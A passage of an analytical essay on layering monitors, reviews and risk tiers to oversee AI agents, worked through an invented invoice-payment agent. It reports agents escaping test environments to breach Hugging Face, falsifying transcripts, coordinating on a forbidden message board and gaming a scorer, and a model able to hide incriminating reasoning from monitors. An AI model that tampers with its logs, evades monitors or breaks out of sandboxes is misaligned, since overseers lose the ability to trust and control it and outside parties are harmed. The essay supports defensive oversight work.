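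The company could also run the monitor less often. If it checked only the payment call, with the whole run up to step 38 as context, the same 0.1% rate would produce about two false alarms a day. Precision would rise to nearly 50% if recall stayed at 90%. The company would lose some early warning, which matters little for an agent that can do most of its damage only when it makes a payment. Checking only the payment call would be a poor choice for an agent that can delete files at any step.

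### Passing doubtful cases to costlier checks

Costs differ enormously between kinds of monitor:

| Check | Time per step | Time for 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Yang's core rules | Under 1 ms | Under 0.04 seconds |
| DreamGuard | 25 ms | 1 second |
| The guard model in *StepGuard* | 0.6 seconds | 24 seconds |
| GuardAgent, which uses a language model's reasoning, as measured by Lin and colleagues | 6.3 seconds | About 4 minutes |

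Anthropic's staging of its safety classifiers, with a light check first and a heavier one for suspicious cases, also works for checks on an agent's actions. In Yang's system, fixed rules decide most cases and a language model judges the ambiguous ones. If that model is unavailable, the action goes to review instead of passing automatically. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a separate agent to review only actions that would cross the boundary of the coding agent's sandbox. These include network requests that the sandbox blocks and file edits outside the permitted folders.

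Anthropic checks an agent's actions in stages and has published error rates for them. Read-only tools and edits inside the user's project run without a model checking them. Other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter, and the model reasons at length only about those the filter flags.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
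| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter caught. The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can only lower recall. The 17% miss rate comes from just 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

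At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, checking all 40 steps would flag about 15% of harmless invoice runs, or nearly 300 a day. If only five steps in each run change anything and the monitor skips the rest, it would flag about 40 a day. Anthropic also makes false alarms less disruptive by giving a blocked coding agent an explanation and letting it try a safer route. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The invoice agent has fewer alternatives when the monitor blocks a payment, so the company would probably have to send the invoice to a clerk.

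Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. A slow and careful person might do better than the automated check, but the testers' attention faded, and the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are at work. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the gap is large enough that having a human approve every step looks like a weak safeguard.

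Anthropic strengthened the system after outside testers at Apollo Research attacked it, and the miss rate on the testers' attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic describes the overhead only as a small number of extra tokens per call. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is similarly vague, saying that the company monitors all tool-using work by its GPT-6 Astra model in external deployment "with significant compute cost". Anyone budgeting for such a monitor will have to measure the overhead on their own agent.

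### Harm that no single check can see

Sequence rules can catch harm that results from a series of permitted steps, such as the leak through a database query and an email, if someone anticipated it. Risk scores might catch harm that no one anticipated, but the company would need planted cases to measure how often they do.

Harm spread over several runs is even harder to detect. Suppose a fraudster splits a €12,000 invoice into three of €4,000, each below the limit for a manager's approval. DreamGuard starts every run with a fresh summary. Yang's software keeps a separate history for each session, and MI9 discards a rule's state when a session ends. All three would treat the payments as unrelated if they arrived in separate runs and sessions.

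The payment tool can keep the missing history. It could add up the payments to each bank account over the past week and require approval once the total passes €5,000. Honest suppliers with many small invoices would trigger this limit too, so the company might need a higher one for suppliers it knows well.

When one coding agent delegates a task to another, the second receives its instructions as if a user had written them, so a monitor that reads only the second agent's run could mistake an unauthorised task for an authorised one. Anthropic checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available. It checks again when the second agent finishes, in case hostile text redirected that agent along the way. If the second check finds a problem, it warns the first agent but doesn't discard the work. A warning would be too weak for payments, because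 the second agent might already have sent the money.

### Relying on readable reasoning

Many reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text may detect a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity (TNW, 2026).

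There is now evidence of that fragility. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. In an earlier study, OpenAI had concluded that models' ability to control their reasoning text was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

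Those findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so they show what the model can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop reflects better behaviour if the monitor was equally good at detecting both models' misbehaviour, but some of it could come from missed cases if the monitor depended on reasoning that has become less informative.

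A model's design may also affect how well it can be monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language, which would hide that part from any monitor that reads text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original report of this design had caused undue alarm among safety researchers.

The invoice company can't settle that dispute, but it can rely on checks of the supplier register, the payment total and the manager's approval, which work the same way whether or not the agent's reasoning is readable. A monitor that reads the reasoning can still help when an agent's actions look harmless but its stated plan doesn't. The company should measure that monitor's recall with and without the reasoning text, and again whenever the vendor changes the model. If recall falls from 90% to 30% without the text, most of the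 monitor's protection depends on text that the vendor could remove in its next release.

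## Combining the three layers into one tier

After ten weeks of live operation, the company has three pieces of evidence about the invoice agent. The agent handled all 600 ordinary test invoices correctly. Clerks have since read 3,000 randomly chosen live runs and found three bad ones. This morning, a monitor raised an alarm because the agent had drafted two €4,500 payments for a single €9,000 invoice, both below the €5,000 limit for a manager's approval.

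These three kinds of evidence are hard to put on one scale. The test result sets a ceiling on the share of runs that go wrong, but it is more than ten weeks old. The clerks' count estimates the same share from real work, but took 15 days to collect. The alarm arrived within seconds, but it concerns only one run and may well be false, since a monitor that checks every step can have a precision of only 2%. The company should decide how much weight to give each kind before they conflict, because after that the decision will probably be made by whoever is in the biggest hurry.

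### A tier table for the invoice agent

The table below is an invented example, and a company would have to set its own cut-offs. Each cell describes evidence that, on its own, would point to that tier. The percentages are 95% upper bounds on the share of runs that go wrong. Each tier keeps the oversight of the tiers below it, except where stricter oversight replaces it.

| Tier | Starting condition | Tests | Reviewed live runs | Live alarms | Oversight |
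|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent only reads or drafts, and a person carries out every action | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% | Slips with no effect outside the run | Fixed limits on permissions; clerks read 20 runs a week |
| 2 | The agent makes changes that people can easily undo | Up to 0.5% | Up to 0.5% | A recoverable mistake, such as paying an honest supplier twice | Rules over sequences of actions; clerks read 50 runs a day |
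| 3 | The agent takes irreversible actions without prior approval | Up to 2% | Up to 2% | An action outside the task, such as opening personnel files | A monitor checks every payment before it goes out; clerks read 200 runs a day |
| 4 | A single action could cause a loss the company couldn't absorb | Over 2% | Over 2% | An attempt to get around a control, such as splitting a payment | A person approves every payment, or the agent loses the payment tool |

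The invoice agent starts in tier 3 because it can pay suppliers without asking anyone. Its clean tests give an upper bound of 0.5%, and its reviewed runs give one of about 0.26%. Both bounds point to tier 2, but the alarm points to tier 4.

With upper bounds, an agent can't qualify for a low tier on a small sample, even one with no failures. An agent that has passed all 50 of its tests could still fail up to 5.8% of the time, so its tests point to tier 4.

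The company should also check that each piece of evidence still describes the agent it is running. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid, meaning authentic and not expired, from evidence that is applicable to the current system and its surroundings. If the company changed the model, for instance, the 600 test results would still be valid but might no longer be applicable. Evidence can also stop being applicable when the agent hasn't changed. In one of Shajari's examples, a company tests a trading agent in calm markets and the market then becomes volatile.

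### Averages and maximums

Averaging the three results, the simplest way to combine them, would leave the agent in tier 3 despite a possible attempt to avoid a manager's approval. The average is (2 + 2 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7, which rounds to 3. Adding a fourth source of evidence that pointed to tier 2 would lower the average to 2.5, although the alarm would be just as serious.

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a proposal for governing agents in banks, share Liu and colleagues' objection to averaging and want payment access and irreversible actions to count in full. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends a series of gates for a similar reason. An agent has to pass offline tests, then stress tests in a sandbox, then a limited live trial, so a good average can't make up for failing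 in rare but foreseeable conditions.

Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but it puts the agent in tier 4 after every serious alarm, true or false. The monitor that checks every step raises about 80 alarms a day. Even if only one in 20 concerned an attempt to avoid a control, the agent would enter tier 4 four times a day. A person would then have to approve up to 2,000 payments a day, but the clerks can read only 200 runs a day. The clerks would either pay suppliers late or approve payments without reading them.

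The maximum works much better for a single action. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose a series of checks called RiskGate. Each check can restrict an action but can't relax an earlier decision, so the action goes ahead only if every check allows it. They argue that an attacker could otherwise trick the system into loosening its limits. A needless block delays one payment, which seems acceptable, although they haven't yet measured how often this would happen.

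RiskGate's automatic controller can likewise tighten its settings or stop the agent, but it can't loosen the settings. If a tier worked this way, false alarms alone would eventually raise it to the top level, where it would stay until someone reset it.

A company could also take the middle value, which here is 2. But then the alarm would have no effect until another layer matched it, and the clerks might need weeks to find a second case.

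### The state of a run and the tier of the agent

The company can avoid this choice by separately recording a temporary state for each run, such as normal, held or stopped, and a lasting tier for the agent. This morning's alarm puts one run on hold, but the agent stays in tier 3. A clerk then opens the purchase order. If it specifies two instalments, the clerk releases the payments and takes no further action. If it doesn't, and the agent split the payment to avoid the manager, the company has a confirmed serious failure and moves the agent to tier 4.

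Narayanan and Nagaraj similarly separate an agent's tier from its runtime status in their scheme for banks. The tier reflects the harm the agent's design makes possible, while the status reflects whether people can currently trust it. They point out that if a high risk score were enough to quarantine an agent, no high-risk agent could ever work. Their scheme assigns the status to the whole agent rather than to a single run, but the reasoning also applies to single runs.

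Shajari places the permission check closer to the individual action. In one example, a trading agent has standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. An $8,000 order still has to wait because it lacks the required compliance clearance. The agent's standing permission doesn't change, so its other orders can go ahead.

The two records also allow different standards of evidence. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that a single threshold merges the decision to review something with the decision to take the agent offline. When their monitor measures a moderate change in an agent's reasoning, a person reviews it. The agent goes offline only if the change exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or stays unresolved for too long. They have tried this only in a simulation, so the factor of 1.5 is a guess. Still, mistakenly holding one invoice does little harm, so it can be done on weaker evidence than changing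 the tier.

A serious objection to this separation is that all the runs share one configuration. If a false note in the agent's memory has led it to split payments, other runs may be doing the same thing, and holding one invoice doesn't stop them. If a clerk takes two hours to investigate, the agent completes about 167 more runs in that time. The maximum rule would have put all those runs under human approval.

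I think the objection is right about faults that runs share, so an alarm sometimes has to affect more than its own run. While a serious alarm is open, the company could also hold every run that involves the same supplier or reads the same memory note.

The company could also count alarms and raise the tier temporarily after ten in a day, without waiting for clerks to confirm them. With the cheaper monitor that checks only the payment call, it expects about 3.8 alarms a day, of which about half are real. If alarms arrive independently, there would be ten or more in a day by chance about twice a year, and the company would raise the tier needlessly each time. This rule wouldn't catch a fault that empties the account within minutes, so the company also needs a fixed cap on total daily payments.

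### A pooled estimate of the failure rate

Tests and reviewed runs both count failures, so the company can combine them statistically. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a description of what the company believes before seeing any data. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n runs, the average estimate is then

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The 600 clean tests give an estimated failure rate of 1/602, or about 0.17%. Adding the three failures in 3,000 reviewed runs changes the estimate to 4/3,602, or about 0.11%. At 2,000 runs a day, the company should expect about 2.2 failures a day. The 95% interval is about 0.03% to 0.24%, or 0.6 to 4.9 failures a day.

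The uniform prior has only as much influence as two imaginary runs, one good and one bad. It therefore hardly matters next to 3,600 real runs, even though its mean failure rate of 50% is unrealistic.

The more important assumption is that tests and real use share one failure rate. These numbers can't confirm it, because an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through 600 tests without a failure 55% of the time, so clean tests would be unsurprising whether or not the rates were equal. The result doesn't depend much on the tests here, since the reviewed runs alone give about 0.13%. The assumption would matter far more with 6,000 clean tests and three failures in only 300 reviewed runs. Pooling those would give 0.06%, while the reviewed runs alone would give 1.3%.

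#### Separate estimates for separate failures

A single failure rate also combines mistakes that have little in common. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian model for tracking AI risk over time, criticises earlier frameworks, including RiskGate, for not dividing risk into sources that people can diagnose separately. That seems a little unfair to RiskGate, which has separate terms for changes in behaviour, bias between groups and dangerous sequences of actions. But separating the sources of risk is important for the invoice agent.

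Suppose all three failures were duplicate payments to honest suppliers. The company has then seen no fraudulent payments in 3,600 runs, so the rate could still be as high as 0.083%, or 1.7 a day. Only about two forged invoices arrive each day, so the pooled data would be consistent with the agent paying most of them. The separate test with forged invoices put the limit at about one fraudulent payment every 17 days, provided the forgeries were realistic. The company should therefore rely mainly on telemetry for duplicates and on tests for fraud, with a separate estimate and cut-off for each.

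#### Adding a live alarm

An alarm is evidence about one run, and the probability that the flagged run is bad is the monitor's precision. Precision is about 50% for the monitor that checks only the payment call and 2% for the one that checks every step.

Either result may justify holding a payment, but neither is much evidence of the agent's failure rate, because the company already expected about two bad runs a day. Clerks also shouldn't add flagged runs to the pooled count, since the monitor selected them because they looked suspicious.

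The company will want to update its estimate as new reviews come in, but repeated checks can raise the chance of a false alarm. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns against repeatedly checking a confidence interval designed for a single look at a fixed sample. If the company tests each month's new data with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over a year (1 − 0.95¹²). It needs either a method designed for repeated checks or a stricter monthly threshold.

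### Warning levels for AI in general

The weight given to evidence can also depend on where it comes from. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes warning levels based largely on this idea. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed to anticipate threats such as missile launches. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. The seven indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

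| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Production incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
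| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work |

The levels describe the state of AI systems in general, and the documented examples come from many models and laboratories. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now.

For one company with one agent, the most useful idea is that different indicators in the same case reinforce each other. Suppose one monitor detects split payments and another detects skipped register checks, and each raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless runs. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm on the same run only once every 500 days or so. One strange invoice could trigger both, so this would happen more often, but two different alarms in one run are still much stronger evidence than one.

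Comparing suspicious payments across suppliers is the equivalent of looking for consistent patterns across deployments. If the payments involve a single supplier, the cause may be one fraudster, but if they involve 15 unrelated suppliers, the agent is a more likely cause and the company should consider raising the agent's tier.

Ranking research below production does not carry over well to pre-deployment tests. A laboratory finding about one model may not apply to others, so it makes sense to treat it as weak evidence about AI in general. But when the invoice agent pays a forged invoice in a test, the failure is in the same configuration the company wants to use. It would be strange to call this a low-level warning because nobody has lost money, since the test exists to find such failures before release.

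The wording for level 4 would also need to make clear whether an incident has to meet all the conditions or just one. A duplicate payment of €50 is measurable harm, and if that alone were enough, the company would declare a severe emergency almost every day.

### Raising and lowering a tier

Both the tests and the reviewed runs point to tier 2, so the company might want to reduce the agent's oversight. The proposal by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues deliberately makes this difficult. Their levels run the other way, from L0, where a person reviews every output, to L4, the most autonomous. An agent moves up only when a person formally approves the change, with evidence from stress tests, a way to reverse the change and a date by which the agent must qualify again. Material changes also need independent validation. A violation, a change in collective behaviour or repeated attempts close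 to the limits of the agent's authority can trigger an immediate downgrade or suspension.

Several other proposals have the same asymmetry:

| Proposal | More autonomy | Less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| *HAIF* (2026), for teams of people and AI | At least 3, 5 or 8 work cycles at the current level, depending on the level, with few errors and no critical ones | Immediately after a critical error, or after two cycles with too many errors; any team member can trigger it |
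| *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) | Evidence of competence at a particular skill, plus a person's recorded approval | Automatically, when quality falls |
| *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), for network operations | Sustained performance above the threshold on every measure | Possible demotion when people repeatedly override the agent |
| *Soei* (2026), for coding agents | Test results that meet the requirements for a level | Automatically, when repeated tests or production evidence cross a threshold |

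The asymmetry makes sense for the invoice agent because raising the tier unnecessarily would waste clerks' time, while lowering it too soon could send money to a fraudster. A lower tier also produces less evidence. In tier 2, clerks read 50 runs a day instead of 200, so they would take four times as long to notice a higher failure rate.

Unlike the rest, *Soei* grants autonomy once the test results are good enough. I would still require a person's approval, since someone has to check that the tests cover the work the agent will do autonomously.

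HAIF's minimum periods are easy to follow, but the number of runs matters more than the number of cycles. Eight clean cycles of ten runs each are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3.7%. If the clerks read 1,400 of the invoice agent's runs each week and found no failures for eight weeks, that limit would be about 0.03%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires a power analysis, which calculates how much evidence is needed to detect a problem. If an agent performs an action too rarely, even a clean record can't justify giving it more autonomy.

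#### What a clean record leaves out

Oversight can also make an agent's record look better than the agent deserves. Suppose the agent attempts ten bad payments, and a monitor blocks eight before the money leaves. A record of completed payments contains only two failures, but removing the monitor would expose the company to all ten. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes this as survivorship bias, because proposals that never go ahead disappear from the record. The company should count blocked attempts as failures when it considers lowering a tier.

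If an incident was rare, clean runs after it are weak evidence that the problem is fixed. An agent that splits payments to avoid approval once in 100,000 runs has a 55% chance of completing the next month's 60,000 runs without doing it again, even if nobody has fixed anything. The agent should leave tier 4 after such an incident only if there is an explanation of the cause and a test that reproduced the behaviour before the repair and no longer does.

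A good record makes a bad payment less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if one happens. I would therefore let good behaviour reverse an earlier move to a higher tier, but not take an agent below its starting tier. The invoice agent stays in tier 3 for now, despite two results that point to tier 2.

The company can reduce oversight below 200 reviews a day by changing what the agent can do. For example, if the bank held all payments until the evening and clerks could reliably cancel them, the payments would become reversible and the starting condition for tier 2 would apply. The company would then need to check that its old evidence still covered the new arrangement and that someone looked at the payments before the evening.

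### What existing standards require

No published standard appears to prescribe how to combine these three kinds of evidence into one tier. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues connect their proposal to the EU AI Act, Singapore's guidance on agents and NIST's work on agent standards. They find that the guidance from Singapore and NIST converges on monitoring agents while they run, limiting their autonomy and making it possible to trace who is responsible. But they describe their own scheme as one way to provide the evidence regulators need, and say the law doesn't already require it.

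Syed and colleagues link an agent's tier to the evidence it needs. Critical uses require a formal safety analysis and independent testers who try to make the system fail, while moderate-risk uses rely on standard tests and automated monitoring. This helps a company decide what evidence to collect, but it doesn't specify which tier applies when an agent passes a test and also triggers an alarm in live operation. An auditor could check whether the company followed its own table, but would have no external standard for judging whether 0.5% was a sensible threshold.

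## What the layers miss together and how to test them

The invoice company has a monitor that checks each payment before it goes out, and people or software that review finished runs. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of bad runs, and a review of every finished run catches 70%. If their misses are independent, 3% of bad runs escape both (0.1 × 0.3). If the review misses every run that the monitor missed, 10% escape, the same as with the monitor alone.

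At two bad runs a day, the company has about 730 a year:

| Runs reviewed | Escapes if misses are independent | Escapes if misses coincide |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3%, or 22 a year | 10%, or 73 a year |
| One in ten, at random | 9.3%, or 68 a year | 10%, or 73 a year |

The second row is closer to the company's real position, because its clerks can read only 200 of the 2,000 runs a day. A random tenth of the runs contains about a tenth of the bad ones, and the clerks miss some of those, so they find 7% of all bad runs and miss 93%. Whether the layers share weaknesses hardly matters at this level of review, since nobody opened most of the missed runs, but it becomes important once software reviews every run.

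Layers can miss the same bad runs even if they share no defect, because some bad runs are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a tenth of bad runs involve a careful forgery. The monitor catches 96% of the ordinary bad runs and 36% of the careful forgeries, while the review catches 75% and 25%. Overall recall is still 90% for the monitor and 70% for the review, and multiplying their overall miss rates gives 3% of bad runs escaping both. But even if the misses are independent within each group, 5.7% escape, and more than four in five of those are careful forgeries.

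### Why layers miss the same runs

A false entry in a log can mislead every layer that reads it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation, sent investigators to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Still, an agent that can change its own record could mislead a live monitor and a later reviewer with a single edit. A record the agent can't edit, such as a bank's statement of its payments, is therefore a better second source than another reading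 of the same log.

Using one model as both monitor and reviewer causes a similar problem. If a forged invoice includes a note that someone has confirmed the new bank account by phone, and the model accepts the note during the run, it will probably accept it again when it reviews the run that evening. A model from another vendor might be less likely to accept it. A lookup in the supplier register is more independent still, because nothing written on the invoice can change the register.

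An untested assumption can defeat all three layers at once. The company's pre-deployment tests, monitor and clerks all treat the supplier register as correct, and the tests never included a false account in the register. If a fraudster gets one in, both the monitor and the clerks who later read the run will find a match. Every check will have worked as designed, and only evidence from outside the register, such as a phone call to the supplier, would expose the fraud.

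Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, look for problems of this kind in a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They apply three methods from systems safety, which studies how accidents can arise from interactions between parts even when no part has failed.

In Carlucci and colleagues' model, a human reviewer receives the agent's code and the agent's explanation of it. The explanation shapes what the reviewer expects to find, so the reviewer tends to confirm the agent's stated intent instead of evaluating the code independently. They argue that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The invoice clerks could reduce the effect by comparing the invoice, the order and the register before reading the agent's reasoning.

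Management decisions can also weaken several layers at once, because the same policies set the agent's permissions, the alert thresholds and the review requirements. Pressure to work faster, alert fatigue and growing trust in the agent all push managers to loosen these settings. Each exception may be reasonable, but after enough of them, a problem that one layer would once have stopped can pass through every layer.

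The analysis shows how these things could happen, but not how often they do. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and chose not to rank the hazards. The method behind these two patterns also assumes that the agent isn't deliberately trying to evade its controls.

### The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

A real incident is a harsher test of the layers than a model of a generic company. The useful questions are which layer held a signal, when someone read it and what followed. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to answer them for the Hugging Face breach:

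| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who read it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an unauthorised message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | An internal team, at about the time | The leaders responsible for the response in July were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about probing of the internal network | On-call responders, who traced it to a cybersecurity test | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
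| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Incident responders, who found that agents had taken control of the service | OpenAI took the service offline and made fixes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert at the time | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders, who began investigating | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the breach on 20 July |

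The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, while the test was still running. The tool raised an alarm and people traced it to the right test, so a simple count of hits and misses would record a success, even though the test continued. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but aggressive behaviour may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability.

The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it dealt with one compromised service. The people in charge didn't have the observation from late May that might have revealed a wider pattern. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet.

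Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The company mostly accepts this. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI post from the same day, says they "should have".

METR's investigation can't confirm this history of alerts. Almost all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The account of what OpenAI knew in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

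METR has more direct evidence about the agents. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. A monitor that read each run separately could have detected an agent doing something forbidden, but would have had trouble recognising the scale of the operation, because that required comparing runs.

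#### Tests that needed monitoring themselves

The test scores would not have revealed the breach or the damage outside the test. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, but OpenAI reports that their efforts didn't improve their scores.

The tasks themselves were a better clue. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The invoice agent faces a similar situation when an invoice has no valid order. The company should watch those runs more closely, in tests and in live operation, because an agent that won't give up may look for a way around the rules.

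OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but they didn't run on these cybersecurity tests. The clean five-month record that OpenAI published in March covered internal coding agents, so it was not evidence about the tests. Gaps in coverage lower recall. If a monitor with 90% recall covers 80% of runs, and bad runs are equally common in the rest, it catches only 72% of all bad runs.

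OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test of what the monitors would have done in July, because OpenAI deliberately improved their recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident for this retrospective analysis. It doesn't specify how many of those improvements are in the current system, and it gives no false alarm rate. A better test would use an incident that wasn't used to improve the monitors. Paging the team also doesn't itself stop the agent, as the response on 27 June showed.

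For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires live monitoring of reasoning in all tool-using tests and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. This fits Lu's point that tests with relaxed safeguards need their own live monitoring.

Anthropic's disclosures in July and August 2026 support the same conclusion, since its models breached outside systems during misconfigured evaluations. Leaving a working bank credential in the invoice agent's test configuration would be a similar mistake.

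In another incident, OpenAI learned only in August that a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, had been accessed on 18 June, at least 44 days earlier. In 44 days the invoice agent would complete 88,000 runs, and if any records were deleted after 30 days, those from the first day would be gone.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's count of 44 documented incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The count includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it can't provide a recall figure for the industry. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data.

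### When a stop comes too late

A correct alarm doesn't prevent harm if the order to stop comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. People may recognise the danger but have to follow a slow decision procedure, or the warning may wait in a queue before it reaches them. In the company they model, the monitor reads an agent's session only after it ends, so the agent's code may already be in use by the time the monitor produces a risk score.

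Delay can also come from unclear authority. Carlucci and colleagues find that published safety frameworks identify someone who can expand a model's internal deployment but no one who can reduce it. They also describe a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it. AI developers may have settled this internally, but outsiders can't check.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, so the whole process could take an hour. In the July breach, the agents first accessed internal data from Hugging Face about eleven and a half hours before they first ran commands on its servers. A response within an hour could have prevented most of the damage.

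An hour is far too long for the invoice agent, which completes about 83 runs in that time. The company should add up the time it takes to detect a problem, notify someone, decide what to do, and do it, then compare the total with the time left before the payment. If each step takes ten seconds, an alarm at step 12 leaves 260 seconds before the payment at step 38. No clerk can reliably meet that deadline, which is another reason for the payment tool to hold the money until someone answers.

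### How well researchers have tested their schemes

Wang and colleagues' detection rate of 99.81% for MI9 comes from a test in which Gemini models wrote the 1,033 scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. The judge was a separate instance with its own instructions and didn't see the hidden labels, so it couldn't simply copy the answers. But one Gemini model may still have written the sort of obvious violation that another can easily detect.

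Wang and colleagues calculate their reported false positive rate of 0.0121% by dividing false alarms by all detections, so it is the share of alarms that are wrong. It doesn't measure the false alarm rate, which is how often harmless runs trigger an alarm. One false alarm among eight detections in a single scenario, averaged over all 1,033 scenarios, would produce the same figure. Only 362 of the scenarios were harmless, so even if MI9 raised no alarm on any of them, its false alarm rate could be as high as 0.83%, or about 17 of the invoice agent's runs a day.

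The mix of scenarios is also uneven, with 149 prompt injections but only three cases of social engineering, probably the category closest to a convincing forged invoice. A monitor that caught all three could still have a true recall as low as 37% for that category. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live production and testing against attacks on the monitors.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used a task much closer to the invoice agent's. They generated bundles of financial documents, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, and planted one error in each of 100 bundles, such as a wrong total, a wrong quantity or mismatched supplier details. An early-stage agent system processed these bundles, along with clean versions for the same fictional companies and 20 more clean bundles, in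 220 total runs.

The system had two known defects. One stage read every document as an invoice, and the stage that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but their results on runs with planted errors were indistinguishable from those on clean runs. The broken stages had hidden the errors from everything after them.

Without the clean runs, this failure could have looked like a success. One monitor raised findings in every run, 45.7 on average. If every run with at least one finding counted as flagged, the monitor would be credited with catching all 100 errors, but it would also have a 100% false alarm rate on the clean runs.

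Boston and colleagues then used fixed severity rules to select 243 findings, or 2.3% of the total, for people to investigate. They present this as a 43-fold reduction in work, but they also report that 220 of the 243 came from a fault in the simulator, which had counted hidden system files as documents. The reduction is useful only if the selected findings include the bad runs, and there is no sign that the remaining 23 identified the planted errors.

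The monitors did locate the broken stage that read every document as an invoice. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that a company should repair such faults before it tries to detect individual errors. But they tested one system on one audit procedure, and they already knew about the system's defects.

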